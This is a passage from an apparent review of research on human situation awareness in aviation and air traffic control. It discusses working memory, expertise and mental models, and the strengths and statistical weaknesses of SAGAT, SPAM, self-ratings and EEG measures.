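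The choice of measure may also explain why researchers disagree about which level of SA depends most on working memory. Across both groups, Gonzalez and Wimisberg found a marginal relationship between the span test and perception scores (0.32) and a weaker one, well short of significance, for projection (0.20). Gutzwiller used a measure of SA that did not rely on recall and found a link with projection but not with perception. When a test hides the display, even the simplest question about perception tests memory. Gutzwiller's result is therefore the better guide to what working memory does for SA during the task itself, at least for novices.

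The correlation between working memory and SA also fell as players practiced over the 18 rounds, although Gonzalez and Wimisberg had expected it to stay steady. This fits Fracker's prediction about novices, as does Sohn and Doane's (2004) finding in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* that spatial working memory predicted SA best in novice pilots. But the water arrived at the same times and in the same tanks in every round, so by the third day players may simply have remembered the schedule, which a real operator could not count on.

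### Can training working memory improve awareness?

Correlations cannot show that working memory causes better SA, because people who do well on span tests may also be more motivated, or better at tests in general. An experiment that changes people's working memory would be more convincing. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, attempted one with 38 young members of the Chinese Air Force, randomly assigning 20 to a training group and 18 to a control group.

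The training was a dual n-back task. Every three seconds, a square appeared on a grid while a number played through earphones, and the participant pressed a key whenever the square's position or the number matched the one *N* steps earlier. If *N* is 2 and the numbers are 3, 8, 3, the last one is a match. The program raised *N* when a participant did well and lowered it when they did badly. Participants trained for 40 minutes a day, six days a week, for two weeks, a total of eight hours.

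Before and after those two weeks, both groups flew a scenario of 30 to 45 minutes in a flight simulator, with sudden faults and bad weather. The simulation froze six times while participants answered a total of 38 SAGAT questions. The training group's scores rose sharply, while the control group's hardly changed. The difference in improvement was very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations of the change in score (p < 0.001).

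Participants also rated their own SA on a questionnaire. The training group did not improve significantly more than the control group on the total score, but it did on one of the three subscales, understanding of the situation. That result was barely significant (p = 0.046) and, with three subscales tested, could easily be chance.

Zhou and colleagues assigned people at random, so their study supports the claim that this training raised SAGAT scores in this group. It does not establish that the training improved SA. SAGAT hides the displays, so people who had practised recall for eight hours might score higher without understanding the flight any better. A second measure with the displays visible would have helped to rule this out.

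Another weakness is that Zhou and colleagues describe the control group's task only as a "negative control". If it was easy or dull, the trained group may have tried harder at the second test because they expected to improve. Zhou and colleagues also do not report whether the people whose *N* rose most gained most on SAGAT, as one would expect if working memory were responsible. The COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from following participants up, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

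The result is also hard to reconcile with other research on memory training, which often improves the trained task and little else. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge studies that found no transfer to other abilities, and suggest that these had too few participants or too little training. But two of the three they cite are meta-analyses, which combine many experiments to overcome small samples. In the third, Vartanian and colleagues (2021) gave military participants dual n-back training and found better scores on a simple memory test but no improvement in multitasking. An effect as large as the one on SAGAT needs independent replication before anyone bases pilot training on it.

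Overloading working memory is easier than enlarging it, and may be a better way to test whether it limits situation awareness. In a 2010 experiment by Johannsdottir and Herdman, described by Zhou and colleagues, experienced drivers in a simulator understood their situation less well when they were given additional visual and verbal memory tasks. This is more direct evidence that comprehension needs working memory, although additional tasks also take attention away from the road. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to compare the memory tasks with one that is just as distracting but requires remembering almost nothing.

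## Long-term memory, mental models and expertise

Experienced operators manage busier scenes than beginners, yet tests have not shown them to have more working memory. Endsley's explanation is that they recognize most of what they see. Recognition draws on long-term memory, which has no comparable limit, and leaves working memory free for whatever is unusual.

### From a single cue to an action

Suppose an airport controller is watching a jet about to land. Its altitude readout has been falling steadily, but at 600 feet above the ground it starts to rise. To an experienced controller this is a critical cue, a feature that distinguishes one familiar type of situation from the others. The controller matches it to the schema for a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. The match need not be perfect, because people use the schema that fits best.

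The schema lets the controller infer from the rising number that the runway will stay empty for now, that the crew had some reason to break off the approach, and that the jet will need a new place in the queue, none of which the radar display shows. The schema also fills its empty slots with default values, so the controller assumes that the jet will fly straight ahead and level off at 3,000 feet, as jets usually do after a go-around at this airport.

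The mental model then provides the projection. If the jet climbs at 1,500 feet a minute and flies at 150 knots, it will take 1.6 minutes to gain the remaining 2,400 feet and will cover 4 miles in that time. A controller who has watched hundreds of go-arounds doesn't need to calculate this, because they know roughly where the jet will be and can tell whether it will catch up with the slow propeller aircraft that took off a minute ago.

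Finally, the schema may be linked to a script, a stored sequence of actions for that type of situation. Here the script might be to turn the jet away from the departing aircraft, confirm its altitude, ask the crew why they broke off the approach and arrange another. Without a script, the controller has to work out what to do, but can give nearly all of their working memory to that problem.

A beginner in the same chair has to keep in mind the altitude, climb rate and speed of both the jet and the propeller aircraft, while the expert has to remember "go-around" and anything unusual about this go-around. Faster recognition should also show in eye movements. In a second experiment in *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise*, Çak tracked the eyes of ten expert pilots and found that the more expert ones rested their gaze on each point for less time. The sample was small, though, and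 Çak found no other effect of individual differences on eye movements.

The American psychologist Gary Klein arrived at a similar account by interviewing fire commanders in the 1980s. At about four-fifths of the decision points they described, the commanders had recognized the kind of fire they faced and knew what to do without comparing options. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Commanders who doubted that the usual action would work imagined carrying it out and changed the plan if they foresaw a problem. For example, a commander might imagine a crew entering by the back door, foresee that the stairs would be on fire, and send them up a ladder instead.

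That imagined attempt is a Level 3 projection and uses working memory, so recognition reduces the load without removing it. The interviews have the same weakness as incident reports, because commanders described their thinking after the event and may have forgotten options they briefly considered and dropped.

### How sure people are of what they know

Default values are guesses, though usually good ones, so Endsley includes a person's confidence in the information as part of their SA. Two controllers may both have 3,000 feet in mind as the jet's altitude, but a controller who is assuming that figure has more reason to check it than one who heard the crew read it back.

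Confidence affects what people do as much as information does. A controller who is wrong but unsure will probably ask the crew and discover the mistake, but one who is wrong and certain has no reason to ask. A controller with too little confidence, who double-checks every correct default, will run out of time. A good mental model should therefore include some idea of how often its defaults fail.

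### How people learn a mental model

Endsley bases her account of how people learn mental models on *Induction*, a 1986 book by the computer scientist John Holland and three colleagues. They argue that because nobody can represent every detail of the world, people sort its states into categories and learn how one category leads to another. A trainee controller might begin with the rule that a jet descending towards the runway will land.

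Their test of such a model can be written in a line. Let *s* be the state of the world and *C*(*s*) the category a person puts it in. Let *T* be the way the world actually changes, and *M* the change that the person's model predicts. The model works when

*C*(*T*(*s*)) = *M*(*C*(*s*)).

Categorizing the state of the world after it changes should give the same answer as categorizing it before the change and then applying the model. The trainee's rule passes this test nearly every time, but it fails at the first go-around, when the model predicts "landed" and the jet is still in the air.

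Holland and colleagues argue that people respond to such a failure by adding an exception and keeping the general rule. The trainee still expects a descending jet to land, but now has a separate prediction for the narrower category of jets that start to climb near the runway. Later failures add exceptions to that exception, such as a jet that climbs and then turns at once because of high ground ahead. The general rules become the default values, which the person uses when no more specific rule applies.

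This explains why experience improves both comprehension and projection, since each new category comes with a prediction. It also means that experience has to include failures. A controller who has spent ten years at a quiet airport without seeing a go-around has practised the general rule many times but never the exception. Simulators are valuable partly because they let instructors produce failures that would take decades to encounter at work.

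### Driving home without remembering it

With enough practice, people can respond to a cue without conscious thought. Endsley's example is the drive home from work. The driver stops at red lights, keeps up with the traffic and takes the usual turns, then arrives with no real memory of the trip.

The driver probably had some SA, since it is hard to see how they could have stopped at the lights without it. Endsley holds that the driver is aware of the things that trigger each action, such as the light turning red, but not of the process that leads from the trigger to pressing the brake. Memory retrieves the action in a single step. The driver perceives each event but gives it so little thought that they remember almost nothing of it afterwards.

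Automatic retrieval gives good performance for little effort in familiar conditions, but awareness is poorer when conditions change. If the council puts up a stop sign at a junction on a driver's usual route, the driver may go straight through, because nothing in the routine prompts them to look for one. A visitor who has to read every sign would probably stop.

### Where experts keep the details

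Schemas and mental models hold general knowledge, not temporary facts such as a particular flight being at 34,000 feet this afternoon. A controller with a dozen aircraft needs far more of these facts than the four or so items that working memory can hold. Psychologists have offered two main accounts of how long-term memory could help with these temporary details.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan treats working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory. Within it, a smaller focus of attention holds about four chunks. Seeing a jet on the display activates what the controller knows about jets, which remains easy to use for a while after attention has moved on. Endsley has drawn on this account because it fits the idea that people classify what they see as they see it.

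Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed long-term working memory in 1995. On their account, experts store new information in long-term memory within seconds and keep only a few cues to it in working memory. The experts learn to organize these cues into what the two researchers call a retrieval structure. For an air traffic controller, this could be the map of the sector. Thinking of the north-west corner would bring back the two aircraft there, and thinking of either one would bring back its altitude and last instruction.

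Most psychologists then regarded long-term memory as too slow and unreliable for this job. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes a textbook experiment in which people forgot half of a list of paired items within 48 seconds. But the items in each pair were unrelated in meaning, and studies of experts gave very different results. *Surviving task interruptions* (Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, 2006) describes a waiter who could recall a whole day's orders almost without error, and blindfold chess players who keep up to ten games in mind.

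The skill applies only to the kind of material a person has practised with, and it has to suit how they will use it. Delaney cites an experiment in which a woman who had never played chess learned in 50 hours to memorize chess positions. She could put the pieces back on the board, but what she had stored was useless for playing the game. Similarly, a controller needs to store an aircraft's altitude so that it comes to mind when another aircraft approaches the same level.

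The obvious way to test the two accounts is to interrupt the controller. Suppose a supervisor asks a complicated question that takes 30 seconds to answer. If the details of the traffic were merely active, they should fade during the conversation unless the controller keeps rehearsing them. Afterwards, nothing would distinguish today's facts from similar ones already in long-term memory. The controller should therefore forget some altitudes and misremember others, for example by recalling the level at which the same flight came through yesterday.

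If the controller has long-term working memory, the difficulty of the supervisor's question should hardly matter, because the details are in long-term memory and a glance at the sector map restores the cues to them. Recall should depend on whether the controller had enough time to store the details before the interruption.

Oulasvirta and Saariluoma tested these predictions with reading, a skill that most adults have practised for decades. People read an explanatory text, stopped for a 30-second interactive task and then continued reading. The interruptions did not harm their memory for the text, however fast or difficult the task was. In the last experiment, the researchers presented the text at about the fastest rate at which people could store it, and interruptions did harm memory. Long-term working memory explains both results, but simple activation does not easily explain the first.

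However, this protection is incomplete. Delaney cites later reading experiments in which longer and more demanding interruptions reduced comprehension, at least for people with low working memory spans. A 1976 chess study had already found a small but reliable loss after long, demanding interruptions. Delaney responds that the surprising finding was always how much people retained.

The two accounts are also closer than the test suggests. In later work, Cowan counted inactive information as part of working memory if available cues could bring it back quickly. The results are therefore stronger evidence against activation as the whole explanation than against Cowan's account. Fernand Gobet has criticized Ericsson and Kintsch's theory as vague. With Herbert Simon, he proposed that chess experts use templates, which are large patterns of perhaps a dozen pieces with slots for the ones that vary.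 A template is much like one of Endsley's schemas. Delaney points out that few researchers have tried to separate the two theories, partly because Ericsson and Kintsch never built a computational model of theirs that makes exact predictions.

Unlike a text, traffic changes while a person is away from it. Even a controller who returns with a perfect memory of the old picture needs a mental model to bring it up to date.

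### Novice and expert pilots

If experts rely on long-term working memory, their SA should depend less on working memory capacity and more on skill at storing and retrieving flight information. Sohn (1999), in *The Role of Expertise, Working Memory Capacity, and Long-Term Memory Retrieval Structure*, set out to separate these two factors. In 2003, Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane published an experiment comparing 25 student pilots, who averaged 60 flight hours, with 25 instructors, who averaged 907.

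Sohn and Doane measured working memory capacity with span tests that used rotated letters. To measure long-term working memory skill, they showed each pilot two successive pictures of a cockpit for 40 seconds. The pilot then counted backwards in threes for 30 seconds, which was meant to clear working memory, and filled in the instrument readings from one of the pictures. Some pairs of pictures showed a normal flight, while others showed combinations of readings that a pilot would never encounter.

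| Pilots | Recall of normal flights | Recall of impossible flights | Difference (the skill score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 56% | 35% | 21 points |
| Instructors | 65% | 37% | 28 points |

The instructors did better than the students only when the readings made sense together, and their span scores were not significantly higher, so they did not simply have better memories.

In the SA task, the pilots saw a goal, such as an altitude of 3,500 feet, a heading of 180° and a speed of 90 knots, and then two pictures of the cockpit in succession. They judged whether the aircraft would reach the goal in the next five seconds if nobody touched the controls, which mainly tested projection. Skill explained 15% of the variation in their scores and capacity another 9%. The interaction between the two added 7%, because capacity made a clear difference among pilots with low skill but little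 among those with high skill.

When Sohn and Doane analyzed the groups separately, capacity predicted the students' SA and skill predicted the instructors'. But these relationships did not differ significantly between the groups in a direct test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that skill can make up for limited capacity than that pilots shift from relying on capacity to relying on skill as they gain experience. Sohn also reported in a dissertation that the skill was critical for experts with low capacity.

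The 2004 study *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* found that experts' SA depended most on spatial skill at remembering combinations of attitude (the tilt of the aircraft) and engine power. Pilots control these two things directly, and altitude and speed follow from them, so an expert who remembers them can work out much of what will happen next. Jaworski (2013), in *A Naturalistic Study of Long-term Working Memory Capacity*, points out that the experts' advantage in remembering normal flights appeared with pictures of the instruments but not with lists of the same values.

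Doane (2003), in *New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities*, reports similar results from a US Navy project that included 52 student and instructor pilots from a Navy airfield in Florida. This time the capacity test used cockpit instruments instead of letters. The experts did no better than the novices on this test, but they had more long-term working memory skill, and the two measures were uncorrelated. Capacity predicted how often novices chose the wrong controls, while skill predicted the experts' situation awareness.

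A 2008 doctoral dissertation at Mississippi State University, where Doane worked, argued that earlier studies could not establish that people were using long-term working memory, and that its role in SA therefore remained uncertain.

The 2003 experiment leaves room for doubt. Nobody interrupted the pilots during the SA task, and the goal and the second picture stayed on the screen, so they had to remember only the first picture. Pilots who understood the instruments well would probably have done better on both the recall test and the SA task, even if they didn't use long-term working memory in the SA task. Both groups also recalled, on average, over a third of the impossible readings after counting backwards, so pilots could evidently remember some information after an interruption without the help of expertise.

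The dissertation tried to fill the gap by having ten instrument-rated pilots describe their thoughts aloud while watching simulated flights. Occasionally the simulation paused and the screen went blank. The pilots then answered questions about the flight, either immediately or after 30 seconds of a task that fully occupied working memory. Their answers and spoken reports were consistent with a retrieval structure. They concentrated on position and control information more than on exact readings, much as the 2004 study would suggest. This test was more direct than the earlier ones, but its sample was small.

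### What controllers remember

Jaworski asked how much traffic an expert can recall. Three retired air traffic controllers, who had 23 to 34 years of experience and now taught the subject, each handled four 28-minute simulated scenarios. They had radar in two and relied on pilots' radio reports in the other two, with paper flight strips in all four. Jaworski stopped each scenario twice and again at the end. Each time, Jaworski switched off the display and had the controller reconstruct the traffic on a blank map of the sector.

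Triplett, Jaworski and Neville (2014), in *An Examination of Long-Term Working Memory Capacity*, report that controllers recalled five to eight aircraft with radar and three to six without it. The three controllers recalled on average between 71% and 91% of the aircraft with radar and between 60% and 72% without it.

The controllers went through the traffic one aircraft at a time, nearly always starting with its position. With radar, they tended to give its altitude next; without radar, they more often gave the last instruction they had issued. This makes sense because a controller who cannot see an aircraft has to infer its position from earlier instructions. They rarely mentioned speed, and never the type of aircraft or its destination. They read the call signs off the flight strips, and one explained that because the strips were available, "I usually don't try to retain the call sign".

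Triplett and colleagues accept that working memory alone could explain the results, so the results don't establish that the controllers relied on long-term memory. Seven aircraft with a position, an altitude and an instruction each come to 21 facts, several times the usual estimate of what working memory holds. But if a controller stores each aircraft as a single chunk, or several aircraft as one group, the number of chunks may be quite small. The controllers also began recalling immediately, so nothing had cleared their working memory. Jaworski did not test any beginners, whose results would have shown how much of this performance comes from expertise.

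### When the picture is wrong

The knowledge that lets experts understand a scene from a few cues can also make them misread it. Once a person has settled on a schema, they use it to interpret whatever comes next, including evidence that the schema is wrong. In a 1997 simulator study, Debra Jones gave air traffic controllers a false picture of the traffic and then presented cues that contradicted it. The controllers detected the error from only 35% of the cues.

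*Overcoming representational errors in complex environments* (Jones and Endsley, 2000) compared several types of information that might alert a controller to a mistaken belief. Suppose a controller believes that a flight is descending to land nearby, when it is really passing through at a lower level. Given this belief, a report that the flight is following a route away from the airport would be bizarre, a request to speed up would be unexpected, and a question about turbulence would be irrelevant. The controller might also notice that something expected is missing, such as the crew's usual confirmation that they have the airport's weather.

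As Jones and Endsley predicted, bizarre information affected SA more than irrelevant information did. They also predicted that an unexpected event would affect SA more than the absence of an expected one, but the results did not support this.

At a detection rate of 35% per cue, four cues in a row would expose the error about 82% of the time (1 − 0.65⁴) if the chances of detecting each were independent. They probably are not, because a controller who has explained away the first cue has a slightly more elaborate false picture, into which the second may fit more easily. Delaney cites a similar effect in chess, where masters could get stuck on the familiar pattern they recognized first.

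Jones's result also suggests that incident reports, which include only the errors people discovered, may understate how often operators use the wrong mental model.

Jones and Endsley suggest that designers emphasize the kinds of information operators are naturally less inclined to respond to. A flight that matches the controller's expectations needs little emphasis on the display, but one that has left its planned route could change colour so that the controller has to look at it again before explaining it away.

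## Measuring situation awareness by asking people to recall it

People who have the wrong picture of a situation usually don't know it, so they cannot report it. To find the error, a researcher has to compare what a person believes at a given moment with what is true then. Endsley designed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to do this. Researchers have studied it more than any other measure of SA, and several of the experiments on working memory depend on it.

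### From a list of goals to a score

SAGAT begins with a goal-directed task analysis, the kind of interview study that Endsley and Rodgers carried out with controllers. The analysis produces a list of what an operator needs to know at all three levels, and the experimenter draws the questions from that list, as Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) describe in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. The experimenter does not ask about the colour of an airliner, for example, because it affects no decision.

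For the two aircraft on crossing routes, the questions might be these:

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is the first aircraft's groundspeed? | 480 knots |
| 2 | Which converging aircraft have no vertical separation? | These two |
| 3 | Which aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other in the next five minutes if nobody turns, climbs or changes speed? | These two, after about four and a half minutes |

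After three to five practice runs, the participant starts the scenario, which freezes without warning at some point. The usual advice is to wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, so that the participant has time to build a picture of the situation, and to leave three to six minutes between freezes. The timing has to be random because a controller who expected a freeze at the ten-minute mark could spend the last few seconds before it memorizing the screen.

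The displays go blank during the freeze so that the participant can't read many of the answers off them. The participant answers 10 to 15 questions in no more than two minutes, and then the scenario continues from where it stopped.

The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record. For groundspeed, the experimenter looks up the true value and allows some margin, so 475 knots might count as correct. For the Level 3 question, the experimenter can run the simulation forward from the freeze with no new instructions and see which aircraft come too close. The record doesn't contain answers to some Level 2 questions, such as which aircraft most needs attention, so experts with full information have to supply them. The scoring is therefore objective only after someone has chosen the questions, the margins and sometimes the experts.

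A wrong answer may also result from a poor display. In a commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), Charles Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual SA. Ideal SA matches the real situation perfectly, while attainable SA is the best anyone could achieve with the information provided. Billings suggested that if expert operators fall short of attainable SA, the system presents its information badly or their training is inadequate. If attainable SA is well below ideal SA, the operators lack information they need. SAGAT compares people's answers with the simulator's record, which is close to the ideal, so a designer can't tell from a low score alone which of these problems caused it.

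### Comparing two displays

Suppose a researcher tests an old radar display against a new one and collects 80 answers with each. Controllers answer 48 questions correctly with the old display (60%) and 60 with the new one (75%). Overall, 108 of the 160 answers are correct, a share of 0.675. If the displays were really equally good, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.675 × 0.325 × (1/80 + 1/80)), or about 0.074. The test statistic is then

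*z* = (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.074 ≈ 2.0.

By convention a *z* above 1.96 is statistically significant, so the new display just passes.

However, this calculation treats the 160 answers as if each came from a different person. More probably, ten controllers gave eight answers each with the old display and another ten did the same with the new one. A controller who has lost track of the traffic will get several questions wrong, so the eighth answer adds less information than the first. If the correlation between answers from the same controller is 0.2, eight answers carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 3.3, independent ones. The 80 answers for each display then count as about 33, and *z* drops to 1.3. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

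The researcher could do better by having the same controllers use both displays, half of them starting with the new one, and comparing each controller's two scores. Differences in ability between controllers would then largely cancel out.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, examined 38 papers on SA and performance and found that ten had mistakenly analyzed repeated measurements as if they were independent. One paper had 10 participants but used the degrees of freedom for 54, which made its correlation of 0.32 significant (p < 0.02). With 10 participants, the p-value is about 0.37.

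The total score can mislead too. Suppose half the questions were about perception and half about projection, and switching from the old display to the new one raised the controllers' correct answers on perception from 20 to 38 but lowered those on projection from 28 to 22. The total would still rise from 48 to 60, hiding the decline in projection. Endsley therefore advises researchers to analyze each level or each question separately. Green and colleagues describe a study in which operators monitoring an automated system had poorer comprehension under full automation than when they did some or all of the work themselves. A single score could have obscured this difference.

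### Does a recall test measure awareness?

The main objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. Taylor and Selcon, two researchers at the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine, complained of circular reasoning in their chapter of the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues. If researchers assume that SA involves memory and then measure SA by how accurately people recall the situation, their results can hardly contradict the theory.

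In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the 1995 companion paper to the theory, Endsley tested whether people forget a situation once the screen goes blank. Fighter pilots flew simulated air combat until the simulation stopped at a random moment. They then answered questions in random order, so a given question came up almost immediately for some pilots and several minutes later for others. If the pilots had been forgetting the situation, their errors should have increased with the delay, but they did not, even for answers given five to six minutes after the simulation stopped.

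That is good evidence that asking a SAGAT question last does not lower its score, since a normal freeze lasts two minutes at most. It also suggests that the pilots were not relying on working memory alone. Without rehearsal, they would have lost most of the details from working memory within a minute. Long-term working memory is one possible explanation.

But the result shows only whether memory declined during the questions, not what the pilots had lost before the first question or had never tried to remember. For example, a controller might be using ten facts, six held in memory and four looked up on the display as needed. With the screen blank, this controller would score six out of ten after both ten seconds and five minutes. The score would show no decay, but it would leave out four facts that were available a moment before the freeze. This would fit the much higher perception scores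 that Gonzalez and Wimisberg found when the display stayed visible.

A pilot who has forgotten an enemy aircraft's altitude may also infer it from the aircraft's type and tactics, and that inference will be as accurate after five minutes as after one. The participants were experienced, so the study provides little evidence about novices, who have less knowledge to help them store or reconstruct the situation. Endsley later reviewed the research on SAGAT and working memory and found no support for a relationship, although Gonzalez and Wimisberg reported one, as did Çak.

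Another objection is that the method changes the SA it is meant to measure. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, argued that stopping a simulation may disturb a person's SA and that the questions act as cues. A controller who has just had to say which aircraft will lose separation may look harder for conflicts when the simulation resumes. Endsley's second study in the 1995 paper compared flights with and without freezes and found no effect on the pilots' behaviour. This addresses the practical concern that freezes spoil a trial, but testing whether they alter SA would require comparing scores at the same moment between people who had already been through a freeze and people who had not.

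### Asking while the display stays on

Durso and his co-workers developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) to avoid relying on recall. While the simulation keeps running, the experimenter signals that a question is waiting, and the participant accepts it when they have time. The experimenter then asks one question and times the answer.

Suppose controllers are asked which of two aircraft is flying faster. One who already knows might answer in two seconds, one who doesn't know the speeds but knows exactly where to find them might take four, and one who has lost track of both aircraft might take ten. All three would probably answer correctly, so their response times distinguish them. SPAM can therefore measure whether a controller knows where to look, which SAGAT cannot do.

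People also respond more slowly when they are busy, and SPAM scores do correlate with workload. Letting people postpone a question creates a sampling problem, because they tend to accept it during a lull, when their SA is probably at its best. Some SPAM questions are about past events and so test memory after all. The questions also come during the work, so if the experimenter asks whether two aircraft will come too close, a controller who had overlooked the pair can look at the display, notice the conflict and resolve it. The question has then improved the controller's SA and perhaps prevented the error the researcher wanted to study.

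### What the reviews found

In 2021 Endsley published a meta-analysis of 243 studies that had used SAGAT, SPAM or similar measures. Endsley assessed sensitivity by how often a measure detected a difference in SA that theory predicted, such as between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94% of studies, SPAM in 64%, and other real-time probes, which also question people while they work, in 73%. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that checked, and SAGAT in none of 11. If the two methods were equally intrusive, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in forty.

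Endsley created SAGAT, so it is worth checking how the 94% figure was reached. It comes from 64 studies that used the technique as intended, with proper freezes, an adequate sample and separate analysis of levels or questions. Across all 152 studies that tested SAGAT's sensitivity, the figure was 85.5%, still well above SPAM's 64%. But most of these studies used only one of the two methods, so the differences to be detected may not have been equally large for both.

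The way Endsley scored sensitivity is a more serious problem. According to Bakdash and colleagues, a study counted in a measure's favour if it had at least one significant result, however many other results it had. If a useless measure has a 5% chance of a false positive on each question, analyzing ten questions separately gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false positive. Restricting the count to studies that analyzed levels or questions separately may therefore have raised SAGAT's sensitivity partly by giving it more chances to produce a significant result.

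Counting successes also tests only half of what a good measure should do. Gary Reid, who worked on measuring mental workload for the US Air Force, argued in Garland and Endsley's volume that a measure should show differences where they should exist and none where they should not. Few researchers design experiments in which SA should stay the same, so there is much less evidence about how often SAGAT shows a difference that isn't there.

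A 2026 meta-review concluded that SAGAT has the strongest evidence of validity and is the best current practice. It combined 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies and 38 ways of measuring SA. But its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes almost entirely from two of those reviews, both by Endsley, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Many different researchers ran the original experiments, which is reassuring, but the overall assessment of them is still largely Endsley's.

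The meta-review also found little evidence on whether SAGAT is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of how well the questions agree with each other ranged from 0.37 to 0.72; researchers usually want at least 0.70. Some inconsistency is natural, because a person can know a great deal about one aircraft and nothing about another. Reid made a similar point about workload, which can really change between tests even if the task doesn't. One of his participants rated the same laboratory task as much harder on a Monday than on the previous Friday, after being ill in bed all weekend.

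### Do the scores predict performance?

If situation awareness helps people make good decisions, those who score well on it should usually perform better. Endsley's meta-analysis reported substantial correlations with performance, averaging 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. However, these averages included only results that were statistically significant or close to it.

Endsley's reason was that not all SA is relevant to every aspect of performance. This is true, since knowing how much fuel is left would not help a pilot hold a steady altitude. But a researcher has to decide which results are relevant before seeing them. Here a correlation counted as relevant only if it was significant. The typical study had 24 participants, and in a sample that small only a fairly large correlation can be significant, so the average was bound to be high.

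Bakdash and colleagues added the missing results. The 38 papers reported 241 correlations, fewer than half of them significant. The average of all 241 was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the significant ones. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving figures, and most of these were presumably weak. Bakdash and colleagues had taken the papers from Endsley's list instead of searching for all the relevant research, but a systematic review led by Bakdash (2021) found a similar average correlation of 0.26 across 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of SA. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60.

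A correlation of 0.26 means SA scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Bakdash concluded that interventions that improve SA may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision. The first conclusion is well supported, so a company that buys a new display because it raises SAGAT scores should still check whether its operators make fewer errors.

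The second conclusion is harder to draw from the correlation alone. In Endsley's theory, SA makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it, and a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with that. The theory does not specify how strong the link should be, so it is difficult to refute. Unreliable measurement also weakens correlations. If half the variation in SA scores were random error and researchers measured performance perfectly, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 / √0.5, or about 0.37. Even then, most of the variation in performance would have other causes.

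The most recent synthesis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and again found a moderate positive relationship between SA and task performance. Task type had the strongest association with SA of the seven possible influences it examined, so a score of 70% may not mean the same thing in a driving simulator as in a control room.

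### Asking people to rate themselves

Freezing a simulation is impossible in a real cockpit, and writing good questions takes time. Many researchers instead ask people to rate their own SA after the task. The most popular questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor developed from interviews with aircrew about what good and poor SA were like. In its short form, people rate their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demand it made on their attention (*D*) and the supply of attention they had available (*S*). Taylor and Selcon proposed combining the ratings as

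SA = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

A pilot who gives ratings of 6 for understanding, 6 for demand and 4 for supply scores 4. A second pilot, who gives ratings of 4, 2 and 5, scores 7. The second pilot reports less understanding but scores higher because the flight was less demanding. The formula mixes knowledge with workload, and Taylor and Selcon offered it only as a working hypothesis.

The deeper problem with self-ratings is that people cannot take account of what they failed to notice, so a controller who has overlooked a conflict may sincerely report excellent SA. In most studies, SART scores do not correlate significantly with SAGAT scores. They do correlate with workload and confidence, and people tend to rate their SA more highly when the task has gone well. In one study, SART ratings were higher among people who were more confident in their answers about the situation and lower among those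 whose answers were more accurate. Self-ratings are still useful for studying confidence, particularly alongside a test of what the person knew.

Colleagues may judge a person's SA better than the person does. Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag, whose study appears in Garland and Endsley's volume, collected SA ratings of 238 US Air Force F-15 pilots. Supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.91 with peers' ratings, but only at 0.45 with the pilots' ratings of themselves. Forty of the pilots then flew simulated combat missions while two retired fighter pilots, who did not know their ratings, watched and scored their SA. These scores correlated at 0.56 with the combined squadron ratings.

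These results show that squadrons can tell who will do well in combat, but not that they can recognize SA in particular. The peers' ratings of SA correlated at 0.98 with their ratings of general fighter ability, so the peers barely distinguished the two.

### Brain activity and eye movements

A physiological measure could in principle track SA continuously, without questions or freezes. Eye trackers, the most common choice, show where a person looks. This is useful at Level 1, but a person can look straight at something without noticing it, as the pilots in the runway experiment did. Of ten studies in the meta-review that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation.

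In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals from the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to detect changes in blood oxygen. Participants worked on several computer tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in a fourth condition they only monitored automation. They also answered SAGAT questions and completed a workload questionnaire. The researchers obtained usable EEG data from 29 people and usable fNIRS data from 24.

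Festa and colleagues found that an EEG index of engagement, measured towards the back of the head, predicted SAGAT scores even after they controlled for workload, difficulty, performance and individual differences. The fNIRS signal predicted performance but not SA. Participants' SAGAT scores were about half as high when they monitored the automation as when they did the tasks themselves, a much larger difference than most display studies find.

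EEG could also distinguish active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy. How much better that is than guessing depends on the mix of data. If three-quarters of the periods were active, always guessing "active" would be right 75% of the time.

Endsley co-authored the study, which used SAGAT as the standard for judging the EEG index. The index will therefore tend to reflect whatever SAGAT measures, including any contribution from memory. An engaged person probably notices more and also remembers more of it when the screen goes blank. Repeating the experiment with the displays visible during the questions would help separate noticing from remembering. An index of engagement also cannot reveal what a person believes. A controller concentrating hard on a false picture of the traffic could produce the same signal as one whose picture is correct.

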